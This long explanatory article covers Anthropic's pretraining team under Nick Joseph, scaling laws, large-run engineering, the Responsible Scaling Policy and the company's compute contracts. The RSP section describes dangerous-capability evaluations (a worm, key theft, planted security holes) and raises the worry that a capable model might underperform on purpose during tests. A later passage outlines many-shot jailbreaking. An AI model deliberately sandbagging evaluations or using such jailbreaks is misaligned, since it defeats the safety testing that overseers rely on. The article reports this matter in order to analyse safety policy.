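# Who leads pretraining and compute at Anthropic: Nick Joseph, Tom Brown and Rahul Patil

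## Nick Joseph and the pretraining team, 2020 to 2026

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the Claude models. Nick Joseph heads pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which gives Claude most of its knowledge and ability. Tom Brown, a co-founder, is chief compute officer and obtains the company's chips and data centres. Rahul Patil, chief technology officer since 2025, runs engineering.

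Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved the start of the company's next big pretraining run from November to January, ABC News reported on 30 November in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He wanted time to tighten security and improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits what people intend, and said the delay would be longer if progress by January fell short.

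### What pretraining does

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During pretraining, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly, so that the token that actually came next would have had a higher probability. After trillions of adjustments, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, since all of these help it predict the next token. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token.

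Language models can also be pretrained on other tasks. Google's BERT, for instance, learned to fill in blanks in the middle of sentences. In *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws* (2025), an interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, Joseph says next-word prediction was chosen because it worked best in experiments, and that theory had little to do with it. It also has a practical advantage, because a model that can predict the next word can write by adding each prediction to the text and then predicting the next one.

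The score in this exercise is the pretraining loss. If the model gave the correct word probability p, its loss on that word is −ln p, and the pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a large body of text. A loss of 2.0 means the model typically gave the correct word a probability of about 13.5%. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model can compress text.

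Loss falls as compute grows, compute being the computing power that goes into training or running a model. The fall is regular enough to write down, and researchers call such regularities scaling laws. A simple version is

L(C) = L₀ × (C / C₀)^(−α)

Here C is the compute, L₀ is the loss at some reference amount C₀, and α is a small number that researchers find by experiment. Take α = 0.05 for illustration, and a starting loss of 2.0. Ten times the compute brings the loss down to 1.78, and a hundred times brings it down to 1.59. The typical probability on the right word goes from 13.5% to about 17% and then to about 20%. So each tenfold increase buys the same proportional improvement, here about 11%. (More careful versions add a floor, because no amount of training makes text perfectly predictable. They also assume that the model and its data grow along with the compute.)

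The law is valuable because it lets a company forecast, even if these look like poor returns on ten times the money. Joseph told Y Combinator that the relationship has held across more than eleven orders of magnitude. A laboratory can therefore train a series of small models, draw the line through their results, and estimate how good a large model will be before paying for it. Several of Anthropic's founders did this when they worked at OpenAI. Joseph said in a May 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that the early results gave them the confidence to train a model that was expensive by the standards of the time. That model was GPT-3, which had over 173 billion parameters, according to Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*. It cost an estimated $5 million, which is not very much for a company.

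Joseph gave two reasons why many able people doubted that the trend would continue. One is that the method is odd, since nobody educates a child by having it read ever larger amounts of internet text. The other is that scaling is hard to do properly. A mistake in the code can make extra compute appear useless, and it is then difficult to tell the mistake from a real limit of the method. The host, Rob Wiblin, raised a better objection. A model that learns by imitating human text might improve quickly up to the human level and slowly after it. Joseph partly agreed. He said that more pretraining alone would not take a model past people at some tasks, though it would give the model a breadth that no single person has. He did not know whether overall progress would slow down at that point.

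A pretrained model is not yet a product. It continues text, so it may well answer a question with three more questions. Later stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant. In fine-tuning, the model learns from examples and ratings of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Kaplan says RL teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Joseph's team does the pretraining and hands the model over for post-training. Running the finished model to answer users' questions is called inference, and it needs chips too.

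### Why faster code amounts to more compute

The C in the formula is the amount of arithmetic the chips actually perform. Chips rarely run near their rated speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the share of the rated speed that goes into the model's own calculations. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

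According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), a report on Kaplan's post, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. A run of exactly 10²⁶ FLOPs on 30,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second (about the rated speed of an Nvidia H100), would take about 96 days at 40% utilisation. If engineers raised utilisation to 50%, the run would take about 77 days. Alternatively, the team could still train for 96 days and use 25% more compute, the same increase it would get from adding 7,500 chips at 40% utilisation.

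Better algorithms work in much the same way. A new method that reaches the same loss with half the arithmetic in effect doubles the compute, and people in the field call the total including such gains "effective compute." Radar Digital reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for the modest size of the 2026 runs and thinks raw compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do.

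### Joseph's path to Anthropic

Joseph's early interest was economics, and he first encountered arguments about AI safety through GiveWell, a charity evaluator. He then spent a few years on robotics at Vicarious. One problem there was locating an object so that a robot could pick it up and drop it in a box. He told 80,000 Hours that he had worked on this for years and found it really hard. He then went to OpenAI, where he worked on safety and on models that write code. He found the work "shockingly easy": adding compute and training on some code was enough to get a model that could write code. He thought this was because hardly anyone had been trying. By 2024, he said, researchers had used up most of the easy improvements, but the number of people and chips had grown so much that progress had kept roughly the same pace.

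The leaders of OpenAI's safety work left to start Anthropic in December 2020, and Joseph went with them. In his recorded introduction, Wiblin calls Joseph one of the original cofounders. A few minutes later, speaking to Joseph, he says only that Joseph was part of the fairly small group who left OpenAI alongside Dario and Daniela Amodei. The second description is safer because it places Joseph at Anthropic from the start without calling him a founder, which he may not have been.

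His early work there was to make training efficient. Anthropic had far fewer people than Google, and standard software did not do what the company needed at that scale. So the team wrote its own system for spreading training across many machines, Joseph told Y Combinator. It also wrote its own profilers, the tools that measure where a program spends its time, because the existing ones worked poorly across many machines. The team even worked out for itself how its cloud provider had laid out the data centre. Signals take longer to travel between distant machines, and a team that knows which chips are close together can put the parts of the job that communicate most next to each other.

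He has also said that richer laboratories did not get there first partly because some had a culture of independent research projects, while a large training run requires many people to work on the same infrastructure. He added that some of their researchers doubted the scaling laws. He is describing his competitors, and his account flatters the people who bet on scaling. Still, it fits with GPT-3's cost of $5 million, which a company like Google could have afforded.

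By May 2024 Joseph was managing more than 40 people. Wiblin introduced him as head of training, and Joseph narrowed this down: he was in charge of pretraining only. (He spent most of that interview defending Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, while saying that colleagues had done most of the detailed design.)

### How a large run works

Preparation for a run begins with small experiments. A researcher adds an idea to the code base and tests it on a model that needs little compute, then on one that needs more. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that this might take a day for a simple idea and months for a complicated one. Adding people helps only up to a point, because the choice of the next experiment often depends on the result of the last. He said progress comes in bursts, with everything working one month and nothing the next.

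The team also needs a way to tell whether a change has helped. Loss is useful for this, but it is a stand-in for the abilities people care about. Summify's *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws*, a digest of the Y Combinator interview, reports Joseph's view that a good test should measure something that matters, have little random noise, and run fast. Tests that meet all three conditions are hard to find, and many popular ones stop being informative once models score near the top.

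Then the model has to fit on the machines. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models, so take a round trillion parameters. At two bytes each they fill two terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which means that 25 chips would be full before any training had begun, and training needs several times more room for its intermediate results. Engineers get around this by splitting the work in several ways at once:

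- Under data parallelism, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text. After every step they pool their results so that the copies stay identical.
- Under pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers of the model and pass their output down the line, as on an assembly line. Chips at the far end sit idle until the first batch arrives.
- Engineers can also cut up a single layer, so that several chips share one large multiplication. This requires very fast connections, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

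Each method adds some communication between chips, and the right mixture depends on the chip, the network and the shape of the model. Much of the gain in utilisation comes from getting this mixture right. Splitting the work this way also makes the run fragile. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 30,000 would have about sixteen failures a day. Since the copies of the model have to stay in step, one failed chip can hold up thousands of working ones, so teams save the state of the model at intervals and restart from the last good save.

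Joseph worries more about subtle faults than about dead chips, which are easy to notice. According to Summify, he thinks a single bug can derail months of work. A small error in the code can make the model learn slightly less from each word without causing a crash. The loss still falls, but more slowly than it should, and the team may find out only when the finished model's loss is higher than the scaling law predicted from smaller models. Even then, the cause could be in the mathematics, the software that splits up the work, the network, or a faulty chip.

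Joseph therefore thinks good engineers are harder to find than good researchers. He says most of the hard problems concern infrastructure, and that few people can follow a problem from how the model ought to be learning to how the bytes move between machines. He advises students to learn engineering. His view carries some weight because he does the hiring, but it is also what one would expect from someone who has spent his years at Anthropic on efficiency. Research can improve efficiency too, since a method that halves the arithmetic helps as much as doubling the utilisation.

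The team has become more specialized as it has grown. Early on, a handful of generalists understood the entire system. Now there are specialists in areas such as the attention mechanism (the part of the model that relates words to one another) or ways of splitting up the work. They get more out of each part, but Joseph told Y Combinator that fewer people see the whole and that a team of specialists may be less inclined to take big risks. There is also a danger that only one person understands some vital piece.

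Joseph sounds least certain about data. According to Summify, he responds to the common claim that AI companies are running out of text by saying that nobody really knows how large the useful part of the internet is, or whether new text appears fast enough to keep up with the growth in compute. Text written by AI models can pass on a strong model's abilities to a weaker one, but it can also reinforce the strong model's errors, and more and more of it appears on the web whether a company wants it or not.

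### What share of the compute pretraining takes

In May 2024 Joseph told 80,000 Hours that pretraining had historically taken a large fraction of the compute, "maybe 99% in many cases". That figure is now out of date. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) dates the era of pretraining scaling to 2018–2023 and describes a massive shift towards reinforcement learning over the year before October 2025. Reinforcement learning uses compute less efficiently because the model may work for a long time and get one score at the end, whereas in pretraining it can learn from every word. The essay estimates that this cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

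Anthropic's leaders see RL as an addition to pretraining rather than a replacement for it. In an interview that Cockatoo transcribed, Amodei said pretraining continues to bring gains and the company now sees the same kind of scaling in RL on top of it.

Anthropic does not seem to have published how it divides its training compute today. Kaplan has published evidence on a related question, how much of a model's ability comes after pretraining. According to Radar Digital, three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an internal index that combines many tests of ability. Most of that improvement must therefore have come from something other than better text prediction, and Kaplan points to RL. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result, but o3, a model with heavy RL, scored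 149 on the index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. The comparison is rough because the two companies measure loss on different text and the index results come from different test settings. These results also don't show what percentage of compute each stage uses, since a stage can add a lot of ability with little compute, or little ability with a lot of compute.

Inference and training share the same supply of chips. In the 2024 interview Joseph named people and time as the main bottlenecks, and said that Anthropic had quite a lot of compute. But in the autumn of 2025 he told Y Combinator that outsiders do not realise how short of chips AI research is. The shortage affects how models are designed. His team now works with the inference team before training starts, because a model that is slightly worse on paper but needs much less compute to run can serve far more users from the same chips.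 Those users' fees help pay for more compute.

Companies do most of their alignment work in post-training, where they can iterate more quickly than in pretraining. But Joseph has suggested that values a model acquires in pretraining might be more robust, which would be a reason to move some of that work into pretraining despite the slower pace.

### Karpathy's team

In May 2026 Andrej Karpathy joined the pretraining team that Joseph heads. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, then director of AI at Tesla, and later became probably the best-known online teacher of AI. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, his job is to help launch a new team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research.

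If people and time limit the team, as Joseph's description of the work suggests, then an AI system that can write an idea into the code base, run small experiments and hunt for bugs would ease the shortage of people and some of the shortage of time. It would help less with the large runs, because the chips determine how long those take, and it may increase competition for chips, since more ideas mean more experiments. In 2024, Joseph told 80,000 Hours that a company with millions of copies of a human-level AI would in effect employ millions of AI researchers. He would not say how fast progress would then go, because the problems get harder too.

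The new team appears to have published no results under its own name by early December 2026. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as the 2021–2025 average, but the company-wide figures do not separate pretraining from Anthropic's other work.

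## Joseph's case for the Responsible Scaling Policy in 2024

When Joseph spoke to 80,000 Hours on 30 May 2024, his team could keep training larger models only under the conditions in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). He defended the policy even though it might one day stop his team's work. He said at the outset that designing it was not his job.

The idea came from METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a scheme in which a developer states what level of capability it can handle with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until those protections improve. Anthropic's first version, 1.0, took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023) and was still in force in May 2024. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, remembered the start date as October.

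### Safety levels, red lines and yellow lines

Version 1.0 covered only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by an AI model. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 3 and the other models of the day at ASL-2 because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to add much to what a search engine offers. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

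Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Containment measures had to be ready before training, because thieves can misuse a model even if its owner never releases it. For ASL-3, security had to be good enough that criminal groups would be unlikely to steal the model's weights (its learned parameters) and a state could steal them only at significant expense. Deployment measures had to be ready before release. Leading experts would spend dozens of hours on each topic trying to get the model to help with a catastrophe, and Anthropic could release the model only if they failed.

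Joseph described the tests in terms of red and yellow lines. A red line is a dangerous capability, such as enabling a non-expert to make a weapon of mass destruction as easily as an expert could. Testing for a red line directly would be too late, since a positive result would mean that the dangerous model already existed. Anthropic therefore set easier tests, the yellow lines, which a model should pass well before it becomes dangerous, leaving a safety buffer between the two.

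If a model crossed a yellow line and the ASL-3 containment measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue. Otherwise, it had to pause training and find out how dangerous the model was. If it concluded that the test had been too easy to pass, it would write a better one and get the board's approval before resuming. If the model was close to the red line, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place.

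Anthropic had a plan for the worst case, a model already past the red line. The company would lock down the weights at once, and senior staff, including the chief executive, would decide whether to delete them. Wiblin did not recall any provision for deleting such a model, and Joseph explained the supposed omission by saying that, with the buffer, Anthropic should never train one.

### Effective compute and the size of the buffer

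Tests fell due after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a run, and also every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Wiblin described the trigger as a fourfold rise in training compute or data, but the measure in version 1.0 includes better algorithms:

growth in effective compute = growth in hardware compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency

If Joseph's team doubled its hardware compute and used methods that were twice as efficient, the combined increase was fourfold and the tests were due. Anthropic proposed to track this increase through the model's loss. Under the illustrative scaling law used earlier (α = 0.05), a fourfold increase lowers the loss from 2.0 to about 1.87.

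Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer. Suppose a model first crosses a yellow line at 1 unit of effective compute and becomes dangerous at 6. In the worst case, one test runs at 0.99, just before the model crosses the line, and the next runs at 3.96, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought that margin too narrow. As Wiblin reported the objection, the margin might not cover a sudden jump in ability or a failure by testers to bring out everything a model could do. The arithmetic supports him. If weak testing detects the yellow line only at 2 units instead of 1, a model tested at 1.99 would reach 7.96 before the next test, well past the danger point. Any error larger than a factor of 1.5 can have this effect. The company would then own an expensive and dangerous model and have a strong incentive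 not to delete it. Wiblin acknowledged that with a wider buffer, staff would keep running checks on models that nobody believed were dangerous.

Joseph replied that the exact sizes of the steps between models were confidential, but that the step from Claude 2 to Claude 3 was bigger than the gap Anthropic allowed. The policy therefore allowed less than one generation of progress between checks, which seemed reasonable to him. This comparison helps gauge the interval, but Mowshowitz was worried about the buffer, which only works if the yellow lines are really that far below the red ones. Joseph admitted that nobody knew how far apart they were. He said the clearest evidence that the buffer was too small would be a model that went well past the yellow line between two tests, and he agreed that this would be the failure itself rather than a warning of it.

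Anthropic confirmed the problem that October. Its review of the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026) lists several lapses, including that the tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged the risk minimal. But existing techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, so the company had relied on observation and rough predictions, and people were arguing over whether six was large enough without being able to measure the buffer.

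The same review reports that one round of tests finished three days late. Anthropic then extended the interval from three months to six, because the shorter one had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. The post *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* says six months is acceptable for now but will be too long once models are closer to being dangerous.

### How Anthropic tested Claude 3

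Claude 3 was the first model to go through the whole process, so the staff had to write many of the tests as well as run them. For biological weapons, they began with multiple-choice questions, reasoning that a model that did badly on these could not help anyone much. They then ran trials in which people worked through relevant tasks with either Claude or a search engine. For autonomy, they gave the model tasks such as adding a security hole to popular open-source code, stealing a key from a mock version of Anthropic's own service, and writing a worm that spreads to undefended machines. They tested what the model could do even if it would normally refuse, because anyone who stole the weights could easily train the refusals away.

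Anthropic ran the tests partway through training, presumably because the step from Claude 2 was too large to wait until the end. Joseph did not run the tests, but all of his team's planning depended on the results, and he did not want to halt a run because someone had failed to get the tests ready in time. A half-trained model is also hard to test because it has not been through full post-training and can look weaker than it is. Version 1.0 of the policy required some fine-tuning before the mid-training tests and relied on the buffer to cover any remaining underestimate.

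Joseph partly felt the exercise was "kind of silly", because Claude 3 was only slightly better than GPT-4, which had been public for a long time without causing a catastrophe. But he wanted Anthropic to make its mistakes while the consequences were small.

Joseph most feared under-elicitation, where testers conclude that a model lacks an ability because they did not try hard enough to bring it out. A better researcher might always have succeeded, so Anthropic's capabilities researchers, who are good at getting results out of models, worked on the tests too. The October review showed that his worry was justified, because some tests had lacked basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A capable model might also underperform on purpose. Joseph hoped that weaker models would try this first and be caught, but he was not certain. His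 other main worry was a danger that nobody had thought to test for, or that arrived earlier than expected.

### Why Joseph favoured the policy

Joseph's first reason for liking the policy was that it separates whether a model is dangerous from what to do about it. Someone who thinks catastrophic AI is decades away can still agree that a model that passes a particular test needs certain safeguards. Wiblin asked whether sceptics had changed their minds. Joseph said some still thought the subject was a waste of time, but he pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies.

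He also thought the policy made safety work commercially important. If Anthropic could not sell an ASL-3 model until the safeguards worked, the safety teams would be under the same pressure to succeed as the product teams. He said that someone from a safety team asked him about once a week when ASL-3 would arrive, and that 8% of the staff worked on security. Wiblin asked whether progress was so fast that Anthropic should start using the stricter safeguards immediately, to gain practice. Joseph answered that companies routinely plan ahead for commercial deadlines, and that imposing heavy precautions on harmless models would delay their benefits and alienate people whose support the policy needed.

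The commercial pressure can also weaken safety testing, because a team that is holding up a profitable release has a reason to find the model safe, and a half-hearted test makes that easy. Wiblin also pointed out that Version 1.0 is full of terms like "unlikely" and "substantially", which the company gets to define. Joseph called the criticism valid. He pointed to whistleblower protections and public scrutiny, and said he would welcome outside auditors, though in 2024 there was no established profession of qualified auditors. He was more reluctant to publish numerical risk estimates. He found them useful among colleagues, but thought the public would assume that a figure like 7% rested on a calculation.

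The main alternative to the policy was an immediate pause in AI development. Joseph argued that only the most careful companies would join a pause, leaving the frontier to careless ones. He could imagine supporting one later, once a company could show that its model had a catastrophic ability and that it had tried and failed to make the model safe. In 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, an interview from earlier in 2024, Mowshowitz argues that waiting is a mistake. He says governments in a crisis reach for plans that already exist, so people have to work out how a pause would function, and make the case for it, well before anyone needs it.

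### Whether Anthropic would keep its word

Joseph's argument against a pause also applies to the RSP, since a company that obeys its own tests may have to stop alone. When Wiblin asked on Twitter for people's biggest reservations, the most common answer was that Anthropic could drop the policy. Joseph said this would be hard because the board had formally adopted the policy, and anyone who wanted to ignore it would need the board, the leadership and the staff to go along. He said he would refuse if told to train a model in breach of the policy, and that his team would refuse even if he agreed.

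Behind the board stands the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic. Wiblin had the impression that the Trust decided what went into the RSP. Joseph corrected him: the Trust elects some of the directors, and would in time elect a majority, but the directors run the company. Under version 1.0 the board had to consult the Trust before changing the policy and did not need its consent. (In April 2026 Anthropic let the Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.)

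Wiblin was not reassured, because OpenAI's non-profit board had also held formal power but lost in practice when staff and others turned against it. Joseph said the Trust's authority was real but agreed that everything ultimately depends on a culture in which people care. The OpenAI case is awkward for him because the staff, the group he was counting on, helped overrule the board.

A harder objection was that some of the necessary safeguards did not exist. At higher levels, Anthropic expected to need protection against the best state-backed hackers, which nobody knew how to provide. Wiblin described a scenario in which Anthropic stops for months while less careful companies carry on, and must then either take the risk or become irrelevant. Joseph said Anthropic should pause and put everything into security. If that failed, it should publicly warn governments and other companies that the danger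 was imminent. He expected them to listen because the evidence by then would be far clearer than in 2024. When Wiblin pressed him, he accepted that Anthropic might fall behind for good and called this a business risk like any other.

I think this is the weakest part of his case.

The policy was supposed to work by making safety profitable, but when money cannot buy a required safeguard, changing the policy is more profitable. Joseph fell back on saying that people do not have to follow their incentives. Anthropic removed the commitment to pause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

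Wiblin also asked about a clause that seemed to free Anthropic from the policy if less careful rivals outpaced it. Joseph said it was a last resort for a high-stakes race, not an excuse for a company that was falling behind commercially. The clause in version 1.0 is narrower than either man suggested. It allows Anthropic to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state's reckless scaling is about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Anthropic would have to consult governments first and, as far as possible, explain its decision publicly. But the board could also amend the policy through its normal process. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider wrote in 2026 that the company had always been able to revise its commitments, though readers could easily think it had bound itself.

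Joseph wanted regulation as well as the policy, partly because an RSP doesn't constrain companies that haven't adopted one, and he hoped lawmakers would learn from companies' early attempts at such policies. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the idea, argues in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that such policies reduce risk and make good regulation more likely, but cannot replace it.

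### Should safety-minded people train frontier models?

Joseph went into AI because he was worried about its dangers, and his job is to make it more capable. Mowshowitz thinks that people who share this worry should not take such jobs. He estimates that only hundreds, or perhaps a few thousand, people are directly pushing the frontier forward, and says that each one's work reduces the time left to solve the safety problems. He also rejects taking such a job to gain skills or influence for later, arguing that company culture changes people more than they expect and that a promise of future good does not excuse serious harm now.

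Joseph largely agreed with him about skills. The field was young enough that newcomers could contribute quickly. It was also growing so fast that he thought his best chance of making a difference had been in 2021, when only tens of people worked on large language models.

Joseph defended capabilities work at Anthropic by arguing that it does good directly, because safety researchers need frontier models to study. He gave the example of many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that gets past a model's safety training by filling a very long prompt with examples of bad behaviour. Anthropic's researchers could study it only because they had a model that accepted such long prompts. The example also counts against his argument, because longer prompts made the attack possible.

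Wiblin asked why Anthropic needed Claude 4 when there was so much left to learn from Claude 3. Joseph said safety research becomes better targeted as models approach human-level ability, although some of it takes years and has to start early. Mowshowitz has mocked people who say both that alignment research is going well and that it cannot progress without better models. Joseph's position is more moderate and avoids that contradiction. Its drawback is that faster progress in capabilities leaves less time for the research that has to start early.

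Joseph also doubted that rivals would slow down if Anthropic vanished and its staff went to work for them. That may be true, but his thought experiment assumes the same people keep building frontier models, while Mowshowitz asks what happens if they stop. Mowshowitz believes the leading companies hire nearly everyone who is good enough, so a person who joins adds to the total effort instead of taking someone else's place. He is also suspicious of helping the most responsible company get ahead, partly because its progress may speed up the others, and partly because several companies were founded on that reasoning and they cannot all be right.

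An episode before the launch of Claude 3 Opus reassured Joseph most. His team had no capacity for a critical research project, so he asked Ethan Perez, one of Anthropic's safety leads, for help. Perez took most of his team upstairs during a company retreat, and they worked on the project for the next two weeks. Joseph concluded that the safety team also considered it critical for Anthropic to stay at the frontier. The story is decent evidence of what that team believed, though people who believed otherwise would have been less likely to join Anthropic. Mowshowitz could read it quite differently, because he approves of safety jobs at companies like Anthropic only if the work does not end up as capabilities work, and Perez's team did capabilities work for those two weeks.

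Safety jobs are less controversial. Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, has since told Wiblin that company safety teams are probably the biggest technical force for making AI systems safe.

Mowshowitz criticized capabilities jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind most harshly. He thought a person could reasonably consider working at Anthropic after investigating it independently, provided they were willing to quit as soon as it asked them to do something wrong. Joseph also advised people to ask the company how its capabilities work leads to a better outcome, talk to safety researchers inside and outside it, and look at its record. But he was less ready to quit. He said that if he thought Anthropic was doing something bad for the world, he would write up his objections and argue with whoever was responsible, because if he merely opted out, someone else would do the work.

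## The compute contracts and the people who run them, 2023 to 2026

Joseph's case depended on Anthropic staying at the frontier, and that takes far more chips than the company owns. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the company's capital spending in the first half of 2026 at just $482 million. Anthropic rents nearly all its other chips, mostly from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. The first three have also invested in Anthropic and sell AI products that compete with Claude.

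### Three families of chips

Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. All of them mainly multiply large grids of numbers. Nvidia sells to anyone and has the fullest set of software tools. Google and Amazon designed their own chips partly to avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin.

Using all three chip families takes a lot of work. Kernels, the innermost programs of a language model, control how a chip multiplies and when it fetches the next numbers from memory. A kernel for an Nvidia GPU will not run on a TPU, so engineers have to write and tune the important ones separately for each family, and work out again how to split the model across machines. The model also has to give equally good answers on every chip. In August and September 2025 Claude's answers got worse for some users, and Anthropic traced this to three bugs.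 One was in the compiler for TPUs (the tool that turns code into the chip's instructions), so it did not affect Claude on the other chips.

Anthropic also built software that assigns each job to a chip and a cloud provider. It told investors that this took "years of significant investment", according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The software now also handles AMD's GPUs.

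Anthropic (2026) gave two reasons for using several kinds of chips when it announced a deal with Google that April. It can match each job to the chip that suits it best, and customers are better protected if one platform fails. Price is presumably another reason, since a company that can move its work to Trainium doesn't have to accept Nvidia's price. In a shortage, it can also get capacity from any supplier that has some.

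This bargaining power is limited, because Anthropic can no longer threaten to leave once it has signed for ten years. It has warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's, and could learn things from its orders that help them compete with it.

### What a gigawatt measures

Companies now describe these deals in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power, because power is often harder to get than chips. A site that drew one gigawatt all year would use as much electricity as about 800,000 American homes. One deal described below covers up to a million TPUs and somewhat more than a gigawatt, or roughly a kilowatt per chip, including cooling and networking. An Nvidia H100 needs perhaps 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. The 30,000-chip run in the earlier example would therefore draw about 42 megawatts, or 4%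 of a gigawatt.

Power is only a rough measure of computing capacity, since newer chips do more work with the same electricity. A gigawatt that comes online in 2030 should provide much more computing than one that comes online in 2026.

Nobody can deliver a gigawatt of computing capacity quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, renting a modest number of GPUs takes almost no time, buying them takes about half a year, and building a very large data centre with its power supply takes two to three years. So Anthropic has to guess demand and order years ahead, and if the guess is too low, it has to pay the market price for more capacity, however high.

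### The deals in order

News about these deals often mixes up investments, firm commitments and optional capacity. An investment is money a supplier gives Anthropic in exchange for shares, or notes that can turn into shares. A firm commitment is money Anthropic has to pay even if it leaves the chips idle. Optional capacity is usually described with the words "up to" and may never be built.

*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors' analysis of other companies' filings, reports that Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. Project Rainier, a cluster Amazon built for Anthropic, opened in October 2025 with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. Some of Amazon's investment thus comes back to it as cloud revenue, as does some of the money in most of the investments below.

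Also in October 2025, Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of computing capacity due in 2026. The companies valued the deal at tens of billions of dollars but gave no exact figure.

In November Anthropic pledged $50 billion for data centres in the United States. On November 18 it also committed to buy $30 billion of Nvidia-based computing from Microsoft Azure, with room for up to a gigawatt of additional capacity. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic is committed to the full $30 billion, but the investments could total less than the $15 billion maximum, which is half that amount.

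On 6 April 2026 Anthropic signed a compute agreement with Google and Broadcom, the chip company that helps Google make its TPUs. Anthropic called it its most significant compute commitment to date, but gave no price and described the capacity only as "multiple gigawatts" starting in 2027. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* puts the capacity at about 3.5 gigawatts between 2027 and 2031, while Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives five gigawatts. Four days after the agreement, the cloud company CoreWeave announced its own deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion.

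On 20 April, Anthropic made another deal with Amazon, committing more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Nearly one gigawatt is due by the end of 2026. AllMind reports that Amazon invested $5 billion immediately and may invest up to $20 billion more. Amazon has also agreed to cap its stake in Anthropic at 12%, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

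**SpaceX.** Most of that capacity was still months or years away, and Anthropic needed chips immediately. SpaceX had two large Nvidia clusters, Colossus and Colossus II, which it acquired when it took over Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent part of them to Anthropic, which raised its customers' usage limits when it announced the deal.

Under the terms Willison (2026) quotes from SpaceX's share filing, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, through May 2029, with a lower fee for May and June 2026. The 35 months at the full fee, starting in July 2026, come to $43.75 billion, and the two cheaper months bring the total close to the figure in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

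But either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, so at any time Anthropic is committed to only about three months' rent, or $3.75 billion, roughly a twelfth of the headline figure. The clause protects Anthropic if demand falls. It also lets SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with Claude, take the chips back within three months, and no one could build a replacement in that time. Anthropic has kept signing deals with SpaceX anyway. According to Forlini, the SpaceX deals it signed between May and October could bring up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029.

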